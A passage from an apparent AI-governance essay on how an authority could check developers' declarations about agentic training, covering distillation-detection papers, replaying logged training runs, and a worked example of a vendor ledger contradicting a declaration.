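*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls it "quite difficult" to tell from a model alone whether it learned from a teacher. This is much easier with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method measures how much more the later version favours each candidate teacher's outputs than the earlier one did, and in the paper's experiments it identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy. An authority could require developers to keep such checkpoints. The paper does not establish how well the method works when a model has several teachers or goes through several rounds of imitation, as commercial models often do.

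*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) presents a method for identifying a student model's teacher using only text from the student and the candidate teachers. The method identified the right teacher for every public model tested. These models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and other groups had then trained them further, some with reinforcement learning. For open models, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's.

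Choosing among candidates works only if the real teacher is one of them, so a vendor that trains a private agent and sells its trajectories would have to give the authority access to that agent. If the authority has the trajectories, it could try to check only whether the student was trained on them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) studies how to tell whether particular questions were in a student's training data, but it concerns written reasoning, so its methods may not carry over to long records of tool use.

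These tests have a large gap for agentic training, because a model that learns only from its own attempts has no teacher to identify.

#### Repeating part of the training

The authority could ask for a record of the training run and repeat parts of the run. *OVIG* (2026) proposes such a scheme for outsourced training.

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training method and how far a repeated calculation may differ from the original.
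2. The vendor trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and commits itself to the record, so that it can't change it later.
3. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals and compares the results.
4. The vendor gets paid only if every sampled interval passes.

If a vendor falsified 5% of the intervals, a committee that checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false interval. But the scheme only checks disclosed runs, so it can't reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned.

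Training may still be dishonest even if inspectors can repeat it and get the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with finished values hidden in the data. A developer could use this to pass off a vendor's checkpoint as its own work. Rerunning the code would give the same result, so inspectors also have to read it.

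*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that repeating parts of a training run can verify practically all of its properties, but the developer must hand the full record to a data centre that both sides trust. For agentic training, that record would include the environments and graders, which raises the security problem again. A simpler option is a signed list of everything that went into a run, made automatically during training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working version, though so far only for models that handle tables and images.

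### A ledger that contradicts a declaration

Suppose a developer releases a model in September and declares no agentic training. A vendor's ledger shows that in March it delivered 400 office tasks with graders, built to the developer's specification, for $400,000. The developer's bank records confirm the payment.

The authority now knows that the developer ordered and received material suitable for agentic training. This justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove that the declaration was false, because the draft rule covers only training that went into the released model.

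| What happened to the tasks | Was "no agentic training" true? | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the released model on them | No | The developer's training logs |
| A sister company trained the model on them and passed on the weights | No, because the group's training counts | The sister company's logs, which the parent can demand |
| The developer only tested the model on them | Yes | Logs with scores but no weight updates |
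| The developer trained a different model on them | Yes, unless that model supplied trajectories for the released one | The other model's logs and the list of fine-tuning data |
| They arrived after training had finished | Yes | The delivery date and a dated hash of the final weights |
| Nobody used them | Yes | Hard to prove, though an absence of training jobs would support it |

The developer will probably say that it used the tasks for testing. An employee told Barber and Denain that one startup's customers made about 10 or 20 training requests for every benchmark request. If that guess is roughly right, buying tasks only for testing is possible but unusual. The guess is a good reason to ask for the logs, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify a fine.

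If the logs are unclear, the authority could test the model. The vendor would write 200 new tasks to the same specification, and inspectors would compare the model's results on these with its results on 200 of the delivered ones. Suppose it solves 60% of the delivered tasks and 42% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) ≈ 0.049,

so the gap of 18 points is about 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. If the new tasks really are equally hard, the model has probably seen the delivered ones in training.

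Even then, the authority wouldn't know who did the training. The vendor might have sold the same tasks to another company, whose trajectories the developer later bought. The declaration would still be false, but the omission would be different. An equal score on both sets wouldn't clear the developer either, because reinforcement learning often improves a model on new tasks in a familiar environment too.

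The omission may also be an honest mistake, since the person who signs the declaration at a large company may never have heard of a $400,000 order. The authority should let the developer correct its declaration, as the OPCW lets states correct theirs, and save the heavier penalties for developers that hide records or repeat the error. If the developer has deleted the logs, the authority may never find out what the model trained on. It could still penalise the developer for not keeping the logs, which is much easier to prove.
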